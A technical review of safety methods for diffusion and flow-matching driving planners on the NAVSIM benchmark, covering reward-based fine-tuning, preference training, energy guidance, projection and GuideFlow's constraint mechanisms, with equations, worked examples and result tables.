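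$$\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}$$

The loss weights these log-probabilities by the advantage of the plan they led to:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{t-1}\mid x^{(i)}_t\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}$$

Lowering the loss moves the predicted mean towards the step the sampler took if the plan did better than its group, and away from that step if it did worse. The factor $\gamma=0.6$ gives the last denoising step full weight and each earlier, noisier step 60% of the weight of the next. The final term, $\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}$, trains the planner to keep assigning high probability to steps sampled from a frozen copy of itself, so it serves the same purpose as the frozen copy in FeaXDrive2.

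Here are three invented groups of four plans:

| Situation | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One plan leaves the road | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0 | 0.63, 0.58, 0.53, −1.73 |
| All four are safe | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| All four fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | none |

In the first group, the training signal is almost entirely about avoiding the road departure. In the second, the plan that scored 0.86 may have covered just 14 percentage points less of the possible distance than the best one, yet its advantage is −1.34, nearly as negative as the road departure's. Because the planner rarely fails, most scenes are like the second group, and much of the training teaches it to drive further. The planner learns nothing from the third group, where the scores don't differ, or from a scene that it always fails.

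The frozen copy is again necessary. With its weight $\lambda$ at 0.01, the score rose from 86.8 to 89.6. At 0.001, training collapsed and the score fell below its starting value, to 85.9. At 0.1, the planner stayed too close to its old behaviour and the score rose only to 88.6.

### The reward cures road departures more than collisions

*DiffusionDriveV2* adapts the same method to DiffusionDrive, starting from its trained weights. It compares plans only with others from the same anchor, because comparing right turns with straight paths would teach the planner to abandon whichever is less common. But if every plan from one anchor collides, the least bad still gets a positive advantage. The method therefore sets all negative advantages to zero and gives every colliding plan −1, so plans are penalized even when the whole group collides. In short training runs, the collision score was 97.7 without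 this rule and 98.1 with it.

Sun and colleagues change the reward. Let $F$ be 1 if a plan passes on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a continuous safety score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the margins are wider and any violation comes later. $P$ is ego progress. With their weights, the reward is

$$R=2F+\left(1-\tfrac{F}{2}\right)S+\tfrac14\,F\,P$$

An unsafe plan gets a reward of at most 1 and a safe plan gets at least 2, so no amount of progress can make up for a failure. A plan that crosses the road edge by 10 cm gets a different reward from one that crosses it by a metre, whereas the PDMS is zero for both. Among safe plans, the safety margin can add up to 0.5 to the reward, and progress can add only up to 0.25.

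The table shows the scores before and after each kind of training.

| Training | NC | DAC | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, PDMS as reward | 98.3 → 98.2 | 95.1 → 97.8 | 94.3 → 95.2 | 81.1 → 83.5 | 86.8 → 89.6 |
| RefineDrive, PDMS as reward | 98.7 → 98.2 | 96.4 → 97.8 | 95.9 → 94.9 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 88.6 → 91.1 |
| RefineDrive, layered reward | 98.7 → 98.7 | 96.4 → 98.2 | 95.9 → 95.9 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 88.6 → 91.7 |
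| DiffusionDriveV2, with a new selector | 98.2 → 98.3 | 96.2 → 97.9 | 94.7 → 94.8 | 82.2 → 87.5 | 88.1 → 91.2 |

Road departures fall substantially in every row. ReCogDrive's fall from about 595 scenes to 267, and RefineDrive's fall from about 440 to 220 under the layered reward. These planners have no map at test time, so they must have become better at judging from their sensors where the road ends, or at keeping a margin from it. But the collision score never improves by more than a tenth of a point, and RefineDrive's drops by half a point when the reward is the plain PDMS, which is equivalent to losing full marks on 61 navtest scenes.

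The three invented groups suggest why. When a plan clips a kerb, some of the other samples will probably miss it, and the planner learns from the contrast. When a collision can be avoided only by braking hard, all the samples may hit the same car, leaving no contrast to learn from. In safe scenes, the planner learns to go further, which brings it closer to the traffic ahead. No one has tested this explanation directly.

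The layered reward alone does not protect against collisions either. When Sun and colleagues applied it without first training on corrected failures, the collision score fell from the original planner's 98.6 to 97.8, while progress rose to 88.8. When they first trained on the human's paths in the same failed scenes, the average score was 91.6, almost the same as the full method's 91.7, but the collision score was 98.1 instead of 98.7. That difference is equivalent to full collision marks in about 73 scenes, yet it barely affects the average score.

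About half of DiffusionDriveV2's 3.1-point gain comes from fewer road departures, and the rest comes from more progress in the other scenes. Some of the gain may be due to the new selector, which picks the final plan. The paper gives no score for the retrained planner with the old selector, so the new selector's share is unknown. But the plans also improved. Of the twenty plans generated for each scene, the ten best averaged 84.4, up from 75.3. The plans also became more alike, with the diversity score falling from 42.3 to 30.3.

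### Learning from pairs of plans

Preference training is a simpler relative of reinforcement learning. For each scene, it needs one plan to prefer, $a_w$, and one to reject, $a_l$. *DriveDPO* uses it on a planner that assigns a probability to each of 8,192 fixed paths. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

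where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the planner and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls when the preferred plan gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy.

How much a planner improves depends on which plans it is trained to reject. Rejecting the worst of 1,024 sampled paths raised the score only from 88.8 to 89.3, because such paths are often so bad that the planner learns little from them. *DriveDPO* instead considers the paths that score below 0.3 and rejects the one closest to the human driver's, which looks right but is dangerous. This method scored 90.0. The collision score rose from 97.9 to 98.5 and drivable-area compliance from 97.3 to 98.1, while progress hardly changed.

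This gain in collision score is larger than any in the table above, although the starting score was lower. Each pair contrasts a safe plan with a similar unsafe one, so less of the training goes to comparing safe plans by how far the car would travel. In an earlier stage of the same project, a planner that learned only from the PDMS had a collision score of 95.3, compared with 97.9 for one that learned from both the PDMS and the human's path.

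### Is this training on the exam?

A higher PDMS is weaker evidence of better driving when the planner was trained on the PDMS. These projects train on navtrain and report results on navtest, so the planner has not seen the test scenes, but it has learned the scoring rules, including their flaws. The rules ignore traffic lights, assume that other vehicles do not react to the planner, and reward every extra metre of progress. DiffusionDriveV2's average progress, failures included, now equals the human drivers' 87.5. The benchmark cannot show whether the human drivers had good reason to hold back in those scenes.

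The PDMS also influences rewards that do not copy it exactly. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets its reward weights with the PDMS in mind. Qwen-Drive, another planner, is rewarded for progress, time to collision and comfort in the ratio 6:4:2, which favours progress even more than the PDMS does. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reran the released versions of Qwen-Drive and measured scores of 87.9 before reinforcement learning and 90.5 after it, close to the published figures. Gains of this kind are therefore reproducible, but this does not show whether they mean better driving.

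Tuning can also leak information from the test set. ReCogDrive's comparisons of different settings include the same 89.6 that it reports as its navtest result, so its developers probably saw navtest scores when choosing the settings. *S2Planner* notes that NAVSIM v1 has no standard validation set, so researchers have to set aside recordings from navtrain themselves. Leng and colleagues did select their models on separate validation scenes.

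The extended score is a partial test because it adds terms that the rewards left out. Sun and colleagues ran RefineDrive on the navtest scenes with the extended metrics, without further training, and list other planners' results. DriveFine is the most useful comparison because both planners' results come from the corrected scoring code. The code version matters a good deal, since *CLOVER* scored 87.2 with the original code and 90.4 with the updated code.

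| Extended sub-score | Part of RefineDrive's reward | RefineDrive | DriveFine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | Yes | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Drivable-area compliance | Yes | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| Ego progress | Yes | 90.5 | 88.7 |
| Time to collision | Yes | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| Driving direction | No | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Traffic lights | No | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Lane keeping | No | 94.4 | 97.7 |
| History comfort | No | 97.8 | 98.4 |
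| Extended comfort | No | 82.7 | 83.8 |

RefineDrive matches or beats DriveFine on all four sub-scores that its reward included and trails on all five that it did not. It leads by a point on the PDMS (91.7 to 90.7) but trails on the extended score (89.4 to 89.7). This pattern would be expected if RefineDrive had improved on the rewarded terms partly by doing worse on the others, for instance by leaving its lane to get further. However, this is only one pair of planners, and they differ in size and training. Extended results for RefineDrive before reinforcement learning would be much better evidence, but there are none.

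FeaXDrive2 shows no such pattern. Its fine-tuning uses the benchmark to choose scenes, then trains the planner to copy human paths without maximizing the score. It gained 1.8 points on both the PDMS and the extended score, with the latter rising from 86.5 to 88.3, and it scores 99.5 for driving direction and 97.3 for lane keeping. Copying human paths also teaches the planner qualities that the reward leaves out. However, the two scores share their scenes and their most important terms, so agreement between them is a weak test.

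*DriveDPO* also reports results from the Bench2Drive simulator, where its planner completed 30.6% of the 220 routes without an infraction, about one route more than the best older planner in its comparison. The experiment does not show whether safety learned on NAVSIM carries over, because the planner trained on Bench2Drive's own data and the paper gives no result without the preference stage. Navhard's shifted starting positions would be a harder test of this, but both Leng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues applied the extended metrics only to the original navtest scenes.

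## How can a frozen planner be steered while it generates a plan?

Retraining a planner for each new safety rule takes time. Guidance instead keeps the planner's weights frozen and corrects the plan while the sampler is generating it from noise. An engineer writes the rule as an energy, a penalty that is low for good plans and high for bad ones, and each sampling step nudges the plan towards lower energy. In principle, an operator could widen the margin to the kerb on a narrow street or add a temporary speed limit without retraining.

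In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) used this technique in a driving planner, after other researchers had used it to generate simulated traffic. Their model, Diffusion Planner, reads a map and a list of detected vehicles instead of camera images. They wrote energies for collisions, road edges, comfort and speed, which users can switch on in any combination. In one scene, with only the collision energy on, the car left the road to avoid a vehicle coming up from behind. Adding the road-edge energy kept it on the road and clear of the other vehicle. Zheng and colleagues show guidance only in selected scenes like this one, so we cannot tell from their results how many failures it prevents. Su and colleagues report such numbers for GuidedWAM, which they tested on navhard.

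### Favouring plans with low energy

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the planner produces the finished plan $x$, and let $\mathcal E(x)$ be the plan's energy. Guidance aims for a reweighted distribution:

$$p_\gamma(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{-\gamma\,\mathcal E(x)}$$

The strength $\gamma$ sets how severely a high energy counts against a plan, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Su and colleagues print no formula for their road-edge energy, so take a simple one. Let $d$ be the distance in metres from the car's nearest corner to the road edge, negative if the corner is off the road, and let the desired margin be 50 cm:

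$$\mathcal E=\tfrac12\,\max(0,\;0.5-d)^2$$

With $\gamma=10$, the weights are:

| Corner's position | Energy | Weight $e^{-\gamma\mathcal E}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm inside the road | 0 | 1 |
| 20 cm inside | 0.045 | 0.64 |
| On the edge | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| 50 cm outside | 0.5 | 0.007 |

The original probability $p(x)$ stays in the formula, so a path the planner would almost never produce remains unlikely even if its energy is zero. This is meant to keep the corrected plans similar to normal driving.

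A sampler cannot draw from $p_\gamma$ directly, but it can follow slopes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating removes the constant $Z$:

$$\nabla\log p_\gamma(x)=\nabla\log p(x)-\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal E(x)$$

Here $\nabla$ is the list of slopes, one for each number in the plan. The reweighted slope is the original slope minus $\gamma$ times the slope of the energy.

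This holds for finished plans, but the sampler works on noisy ones. A noisy state $x_t$ could still become many different plans, and the exact correction depends on the average of $e^{-\gamma\mathcal E}$ over all of them. Computing that average would mean finishing many plans at every step. The usual shortcut is to evaluate the energy once, on the clean estimate $\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$. For flow matching with Gaussian noise, the velocity and the slope of the log-probability are linked by

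$$v=\frac{x_t+(1-t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{t}$$

so a change in the slope changes the velocity by $(1-t)/t$ times as much. The guided velocity is therefore

$$v'=v_\theta-\gamma\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal E(\hat x_1)$$

The shortcut can fail badly early in sampling. In the example of the stopped van, every finished plan is safe, but the first clean estimate is their average, which hits the van. The collision energy is high there, so its slope pushes the plan away from a crash that would not have happened. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, derive a bound on this error. The bound is small when the energy changes gently or when the noisy state almost fully determines the finished plan, as it does near the end of sampling.

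### What the shortcut without backpropagation loses

The energy depends on the clean estimate, and the clean estimate depends on the noisy state through the whole network. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal E(\hat x_1)=J^\top\,\nabla_{\hat x_1}\mathcal E(\hat x_1),\qquad J=\frac{\partial\hat x_1}{\partial x_t}$$

$J$ measures how much each number in the clean estimate changes when a number in the noisy state changes. Computing its effect takes a backward pass through the network at every step, which requires a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. Diffusion Planner, a much smaller model, keeps this derivative. Su and colleagues replace $J$ with the identity matrix, as if moving the noisy plan by 10 cm always moved the clean estimate by 10 cm. They take this approximation from He, Murata and colleagues (2024), who report in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*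 that their method generates images up to 3.8 times as fast as the alternatives for the same number of steps.

Feng and colleagues show what $J$ contributes. For straight-line flow matching from independent Gaussian noise,

$$J=\frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\,\Sigma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the finished plans that are still possible. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ turns the push towards directions in which real plans vary. In real plans, neighbouring points move together. If the energy affects only the fifth of eight points, and that point's offset has a correlation of 0.9 with the sixth's, $\Sigma$ moves the sixth point almost as far as the fifth. Without $\Sigma$, only the fifth point moves, and the plan has a kink until later steps smooth it out.

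$J$ also limits the size of the correction to the velocity. With $J$, the correction is $\gamma\,\Sigma\,\nabla\mathcal E/(1-t)$, which is finite at the start of sampling. Without it, the correction is $\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal E\,(1-t)/t$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 0, where the clean estimate is least reliable.

In Feng and colleagues' tests on simulated walking and running robots, guidance with the derivative scored 8.0 points higher on average than guidance without it, on a scale where an expert scores 100. *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (2024) describes a related problem in image generators. It argues that methods like He and colleagues' still push samples away from realistic ones, partly because they treat the set of realistic samples as flat.

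### One step by hand

Suppose the sampler takes ten steps and has reached $t=0.5$. The clean estimate puts the car's front right corner 20 cm from the road edge, which is 30 cm short of the margin. With the energy above:

1. The energy is $\tfrac12\times0.30^2=0.045$.
2. Moving the corner to the left reduces the shortfall by the same distance, so the slope of the energy is −0.30.
3. At $t=0.5$ the factor $(1-t)/t$ is 1, so with $\gamma=10$ the velocity gains $10\times0.30=3.0$ m to the left per unit of sampling time.
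4. The step has length 0.1, so the noisy plan ends up 30 cm further left than it would have been.

Only part of this shift reaches the finished plan. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m, as in the van example, and the planner's finished plans for this scene are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 20 cm. A 30 cm shift in a half-noisy plan then looks largely like noise, so the remaining four steps remove most of it. About 11 cm remains, and without another push the corner finishes 31 cm from the edge.

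In this example, the derivative $J$ is 0.08, and keeping it would have reduced the shift in the noisy plan from 30 cm to 2.3 cm. Leaving it out made the push thirteen times as strong, and this factor would differ in another scene or at another step. The strength the formula gives is therefore no longer a useful guide, and engineers have to find a workable one by experiment.

### Three ways to keep the push under control

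GuidedWAM applies guidance only in the middle of sampling. The guidance strength starts at zero, rises to a plateau, and returns to zero before the end. Guidance is off at the start because it would otherwise push on an average of several different futures. It is off for the last few steps so that the planner alone can smooth out any distortions the guidance has caused.

The second measure is to divide each energy's gradient by its own length before adding the energies together:

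$$\Delta v=-\sum_k w_k\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal E_k(\hat x_1)}{\|\nabla\mathcal E_k(\hat x_1)\|}$$

Without this division, an energy measured in large units would dominate the others. The weights $w_k$ express only relative importance, and a separate strength $\lambda(t)$ sets the overall size. But the division also discards the gradient's magnitude, so in the worked step, a corner 45 cm from the edge would get as large a push as one 20 cm from it.

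The third measure caps each correction at a fixed fraction $c$ of the model's own velocity. In early runs, Su and colleagues remeasured that velocity at each step, which created a feedback loop. A correction moved the plan into a region where the network had no training, the network's next velocity was larger, and the cap therefore allowed a larger correction. The velocity grew several-fold, and some four-second plans ended more than a kilometre off the road network. They now record the velocity once, at the first guided step, and use that value for all later steps.

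### What guidance gained on navhard

Su and colleagues applied GuidedWAM to DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, three published world action models, which are planners that also predict video. Because NAVSIM bans the use of its map, a separate estimator uses the front cameras to predict the distance to the road edge. The energy pushes the plan away from that edge whenever a corner of the car comes within half a metre of it. The guided results in the table are averages over three runs with different noise, and the off-road figures are calculated from the published compliance scores.

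| Planner, unguided → guided | EPDMS | Off the road, real scenes (%) | Off the road, synthetic scenes (%) | Collision score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW | 30.0 → 33.6 | 11.6 → 5.1 | 32.6 → 28.5 | 82.3 → 82.7 |
| DriveWAM | 35.9 → 37.8 | 7.3 → 4.1 | 23.6 → 22.4 | 81.9 → 82.3 |
| SimWAM | 37.8 → 39.6 | 7.6 → 4.3 | 21.5 → 20.2 | 82.1 → 82.1 |

The reported gains are 3.6, 1.8 and 1.8 points. Guidance cuts road departures by roughly half in real scenes, but by only 5 to 13% in the synthetic scenes, where the car starts from a shifted position. It is therefore much better at correcting a plan that drifts off the road than at recovering from a bad starting position.

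The unguided results come from single runs, which makes the smaller gains less certain. DriveWAM's guided scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. If its unguided scores vary as much, its gain of 1.8 is about two standard errors. The gains for the other two planners are clearer by the same measure.

The guided planners also score well below the best planners on navhard. In Su and colleagues' table, *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), which received further training, scores 47.0 and leaves the road in 3.8% of real scenes and 10.5% of synthetic ones. But it drives more cautiously, with a progress score of 65.5 on the synthetic scenes compared with 86.5 for guided SimWAM.

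Guidance adds less than 10% to the time of each sampling step in all three planners. A DriveWAM step takes 36 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and the correction adds 1.9 milliseconds. It adds 1.4 milliseconds to SimWAM's 16.3-millisecond step and 0.1 milliseconds to DriveLaW's 48-millisecond step. Keeping the network's derivative would more than double the step time, adding 72.5 milliseconds for DriveWAM and 50.4 for DriveLaW.

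Su and colleagues also tested the version with the derivative. It did worse than the version without it on DriveLaW (29.9 against 34.1) and DriveWAM (36.3 against 37.7), and equally well on SimWAM. But they ran it at the strength that suited the version without the derivative, which was probably wrong for it because $J$ rescales every push. The test therefore shows that leaving out the derivative works well enough to be useful, but doesn't establish that it works better.

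The paper does not report how many failures guidance introduced. The energy acts in about 15% of the scenes that the planners already pass, so those are the scenes to check for new failures.

### Why collisions did not improve

The collision score stayed within a point of its old value on all three planners. This is unsurprising, since the results in the table come from the road-edge energy alone. The constant-velocity energy for keeping clear of other road users did not prevent these collisions either.

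The size of the necessary change may be part of the reason. In a test on 40 scenes, the guided plans for DriveWAM ended about half a metre from the unguided ones, which is enough to move a corner of the car back over a kerb. But a car that covers 40 m in four seconds and has to stop for a pedestrian 25 m ahead needs a plan that ends at least 15 m earlier. A gradient also gives only the best small change to the current plan. If a plan hits the back of a van slightly to the right of centre, the gradient may point right even if that way is blocked and braking is the only safe option.

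Guidance can change a plan a lot when the energy specifies where the plan should go. In *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?*, Su, Diermeyer and Lienkamp (2026) steered another frozen world model towards a given braking trajectory. Over 35 clips, the guided plans ended 1.3 m from the target on average, compared with 13.6 m for the unguided ones. The target trajectory was supplied in advance, whereas on the road something else would first have to determine that the car should brake, and by how much.

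The model generates a video of the next few seconds together with the plan, but in that experiment the video barely changed when the plan did. It still showed the car driving on even though the plan had it braking. The researchers suspect the model's architecture is the cause, because the layers that would process the video and the plan together are switched off. Until someone fixes this, the video can't be used to check what a guided plan would lead to.

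### How sensitive are the results to the settings?

The right guidance strength differs greatly between planners. DriveWAM improves at strengths of 1 to 4, but at 6 it does worse than without guidance. The other two planners need much weaker guidance, from 0.01 to 0.10. At 0.20 both do badly, and DriveLaW scores four points lower than it does unguided. Su and colleagues chose 4 for DriveWAM and 0.05 for the other two.

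The networks' different units explain part of this difference, but it persists when the push is measured as a share of each network's own velocity. The best push is about 1.4% of the velocity for SimWAM and DriveLaW, and 45% for DriveWAM. An engineer with a new planner would therefore have to tune the strength from scratch. DriveWAM's chosen setting is also not far below one that does harm.

The timing of a push matters as much as its strength. Su and colleagues compared the trapezoid with a push of constant strength on the same 40 scenes, in all of which unguided DriveWAM left the road. They counted a plan as broken if it jittered more than three times as much as the unguided one. At a strength of 4, the constant push broke 10% of the plans (four scenes) and the trapezoid broke none. At 32, the constant push broke 40%. The trapezoid did better up to a strength of 64 but worse at 128, where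 even its declining late pushes were large enough to disturb a nearly finished plan.

On all of navhard, DriveWAM scored 35.9 without guidance, 37.7 with well-timed guidance, and 31.2 with the constant push. Switching from well-timed guidance to the constant push thus lowered the score by 6.5 points, more than three times the 1.8 points that well-timed guidance had added.

Navhard has no separate validation set, so Su and colleagues tuned their settings on the same scenes they used to report results. To measure how much this inflated the results, they split the 450 real frames into two halves, keeping each frame together with its synthetic views and its paired frame. They chose the strength and the margin on one half and scored the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two scores.

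| Planner | Unguided | Best setting on all scenes | Setting chosen on the other half | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW | 30.0 | 34.1 | 33.5 | 1.9 to 6.3 |
| DriveWAM | 35.9 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 0.5 to 4.2 |
| SimWAM | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.8 to 3.8 |

Tuning on the test scenes added at most 0.6 points, so most of the gain is real, at least on scenes of this kind. The search did not include the shape of the window or the cap, which may also have been chosen partly from results on navhard. The intervals come from resampling the scenes 10,000 times. If the resampling treated frames from the same recording as independent, the intervals are too narrow. DriveWAM's lower limit is only 0.5, so a wider interval could include zero.

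### Combining several rules

In a further experiment, Su and colleagues took the road edge and the lanes from the benchmark's map and added two more energies, one that penalizes driving against the lane's direction and one that pulls the car towards the centre of its lane. The direction energy had almost no effect alone. Together with the road-edge energy, it gave the best scores, 34.8 for DriveLaW, 40.0 for DriveWAM and 39.6 for SimWAM. Driving-direction compliance on the synthetic scenes rose by one to five points, but extended comfort dropped by four to eleven.

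On SimWAM and DriveLaW, adding the lane-centre energy lowered the score, whether it was added to the road-edge energy alone or to both other energies. The road-edge energy is zero for most plans, but a car is almost never exactly in the centre of its lane, so the lane-centre energy changes nearly every plan, including good ones. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' advice to use energies that produce a gradient only in particular situations, such as an imminent collision.

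Adding energies together also cannot resolve conflicts between them. If the comfort energy penalizes hard braking and the collision energy favors it, the outcome depends on their weights. *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?* proposes ranking the rules, with safety first, and removing the part of each lower-ranked push that opposes a higher-ranked one. The proposal is still untested.

### Guidance against projection

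The classical alternative is projection, which lets the planner finish and then moves the plan as little as possible to keep the car's outline on the road. Su and colleagues compared the two methods, giving both the same 50 cm margin and, for this test, the benchmark's own map.

| Planner | Version | EPDMS | Synthetic scenes off the road (%) | Extended comfort, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
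| DriveLaW | Unguided | 30.0 | 26.0 | 57.9 |
| | Guidance | 34.8 | 22.7 | 58.0 |
| | Projection | 37.7 | 16.6 | 51.2 |
| DriveWAM | Unguided | 35.9 | 20.9 | 73.0 |
| | Guidance | 39.2 | 18.5 | 71.4 |
| | Projection | 40.3 | 15.2 | 66.0 |
| SimWAM | Unguided | 37.8 | 18.7 | 72.8 |
| | Guidance | 39.2 | 18.0 | 71.6 |
| | Projection | 41.0 | 14.0 | 65.3 |

(The unguided off-road shares are lower than in the earlier table, probably because these are plain shares of scenes, without the proximity weights that *CodeWAM* describes.)

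Projection is clearly better than guidance at keeping the car on the road. On DriveLaW, projection fixes about 510 of the 5,462 synthetic scenes, and guidance fixes about 180. Guidance fixes only a small share of these failures even with the true map, so errors in the camera-based estimate cannot be the main reason for its weak results. Many of these scenes also had a passing plan available, because projection found one. Guidance probably does worse because it pushes the plan by only a limited amount, and the planner's remaining steps partly undo the push.

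Projection is not restrained in this way, and its plans are rougher. *DriveVLA-M0* explains that extended comfort compares the plans from two successive frames, and a scene fails if their acceleration or jerk differs too much. The extended comfort score is 5.4 to 6.8 points lower with projection than with guidance, and 6.7 to 7.5 points lower than with no correction. In the scenes where both methods brought the car back onto the road, the score was 82.6 for the original plans, 80.7 for the guided plans and 72.5 for the projected plans.

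In one such scene, the original plan drifts towards the right-hand edge. The projected plan follows it until the car's outline reaches the margin, then bends sharply back. The guided plan heads slightly further left from its first point, because the pushes came while the whole path was still being generated. Projection changed the plan in about a third of all scenes, sometimes by more than two metres. In an eighth of those scenes, it found no plan that met the constraint.

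Projection still scores better on the benchmark, because the drivable area is a gate in the EPDMS, while extended comfort is only one of the weighted terms. A smooth plan that clips the kerb scores 0. If projection returns it to the drivable area but makes it too rough to pass extended comfort, it scores 14/16, or 0.875, with everything else perfect. That gain offsets the loss of the comfort mark on good plans in seven other scenes. The controller that follows the plan in simulation also smooths out some of the roughness before scoring.

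This kind of roughness does little to lower a planner's overall score. PDM-Closed, for example, has the highest overall score in Cao and colleagues' navhard results, although it passes extended comfort in only 36.0% of the real scenes and 29.7% of the synthetic ones.

This priority is reasonable for a single four-second plan, since a jolt is better than driving onto the pavement. But a real car replans many times a second, and if a repair appears in one plan but not the next, the steering could twitch. A pass-or-fail comfort score does not show whether passengers would barely notice this or the car would become hard to control, and Su and colleagues ran no closed-loop test that could show this.

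There is also no result for projection with the camera-based road edge, which a planner without a map would have to use. Su and colleagues did not try combining the two methods. Guidance could shape each plan first, and projection could then repair the few plans that still leave the road, probably with smaller and smoother corrections than projection needs on its own.

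## Can safety constraints be built into the generation process?

Guidance repaired only a small share of the off-road plans on navhard, so some researchers have tried to build the constraint into the sampler. Liu and colleagues do this in GuideFlow, a flow-matching planner presented at CVPR 2026, and describe its constraints as "hard". But without a separate scorer to pick the best plan, GuideFlow's plans still leave the road in about a fifth of navhard's real scenes. BridgeGuard, from October 2026, includes a proof of safety, but only for an idealized sampler, not the one used to drive the car.

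### GuideFlow's three mechanisms

Each step of a flow-matching sampler adds a small multiple of the velocity to the current state, so a constraint can act on either. GuideFlow has one mechanism for each, and a third that acts during training.

The first two need a safe reference path, $x_1^c$, to guide them. Liu and colleagues take this path from a fixed set of anchors, either by selecting one that meets the constraints or by letting a pretrained scorer choose. In results "without a scorer," no scorer ranked the finished plans, but one may still have chosen the reference path.

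The velocity mechanism compares the network's velocity $v$ with the velocity of a straight line from the starting noise $x_0$ to the safe path, $v^c=x_1^c-x_0$. At each step the sampler replaces $v$ with

$$v^*=v-\frac{2\lambda\,(v\cdot v^c)}{\|v^c\|^2}\,v^c$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and is normally 0.1.

The state mechanism intervenes once, partway through sampling, by replacing the noisy plan with the safe anchor. The network then continues from there, but the finished plan can still differ from the anchor. At step 40 of 100, the network is trained to handle a state that is 60% noise, so it removes much of the anchor's difference from its usual plans as if it were noise. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m and the network's own plans for the scene vary by 20 cm, an anchor 50 cm to the left of the usual line produces a finished plan only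 17 cm to the left. That plan may be unsafe if the anchor's safety depended on the full 50 cm.

Replacing the state later preserves more of the anchor but leaves fewer steps to adapt it to the scene. GuideFlow scored 24.2 on navhard with the replacement at step 10, 27.1 at step 40 and 25.0 at step 50.

The energy mechanism changes the network's weights. Let $j(x)$ measure how badly plan $x$ violates the constraints, and let $f(x)$ be the plan after the sampler has run a little past its normal end. The energy is

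$$E(x)=\big\|j(f(x))-j(x)\big\|^2$$

and training lowers the energy of generated plans relative to that of human paths. This is a roundabout penalty, because it measures how much further sampling would change the violation. A plan that is off the road, and that further sampling would leave exactly as far off the road, has an energy of zero.

The road term in $j$ also has problems. According to Liu and colleagues' supplement, it adds $e^{\omega d}-\omega d$ for each point of the plan, where $d$ is the signed distance to the road edge, negative on the road, and $\omega$ is a scale factor. This function is smallest at the edge. With $\omega=1$ and distances in metres, a point on the edge gets 1, a point one metre off the road gets 1.72, and a point three metres inside the road gets 3.05. Unless the code sets negative distances to zero, it penalizes the middle of a wide road more than a point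 just off the road. The distance also comes from the nearest grid cell, so it doesn't change when a point moves slightly and provides no gradient. DriveSafer's mask has the same problem.

GuideFlow grew out of a competition entry called CATG. *Beyond Imitation* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CATG came second in the 2025 NAVSIM v2 challenge with a score of 51.31. That result used a scorer and a private test set, so it isn't comparable with the navhard scores here. CATG concentrates on keeping the car on the road and chooses its reference path using its own estimate of the road from camera images. It starts generation from the safe anchor instead of noise. The paper has no ablation, so it doesn't show how much the constraints contributed to the result.

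### A correction that seems to point the wrong way

A small example shows what the velocity formula does. Let the network's velocity be $v=(1,\,0.2)$ and the reference $v^c=(1,\,0)$, so the network drifts slightly to the left of the safe direction. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula subtracts 0.2 times the reference:

$$v^*=(1,\,0.2)-0.2\times(1,\,0)=(0.8,\,0.2)$$

The correction removes part of the motion towards the safe path and leaves the sideways error unchanged, so the angle to the safe direction grows from 11.3 to 14.0 degrees. A plus sign would have given $(1.2,\,0.2)$ and reduced the angle to 9.5 degrees.

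A misprint is unlikely, because the CATG paper prints a plus sign but sets $\lambda$ to −0.1, which is equivalent to a minus sign with a positive $\lambda$. The GuideFlow paper cites an appendix for a proof that the formula adjusts the direction with little effect on the speed, but the proofs in the supplement cover only the energy mechanism.

The published scores raise doubts about whether the program follows the formula. Suppose the network's own plan agrees with the reference. With $k$ steps left, an ordinary step covers $1/k$ of the remaining distance, and the printed correction reduces this to $(1-2\lambda)/k$. The share of the starting noise left in the finished plan after 100 steps is then

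$$\prod_{k=1}^{100}\left(1-\frac{1-2\lambda}{k}\right)$$

| Strength $\lambda$ | Noise left, by the printed formula | Reported navhard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 24.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 23.7 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 18.8 |
| 0.4 | 34% | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 13.5 |

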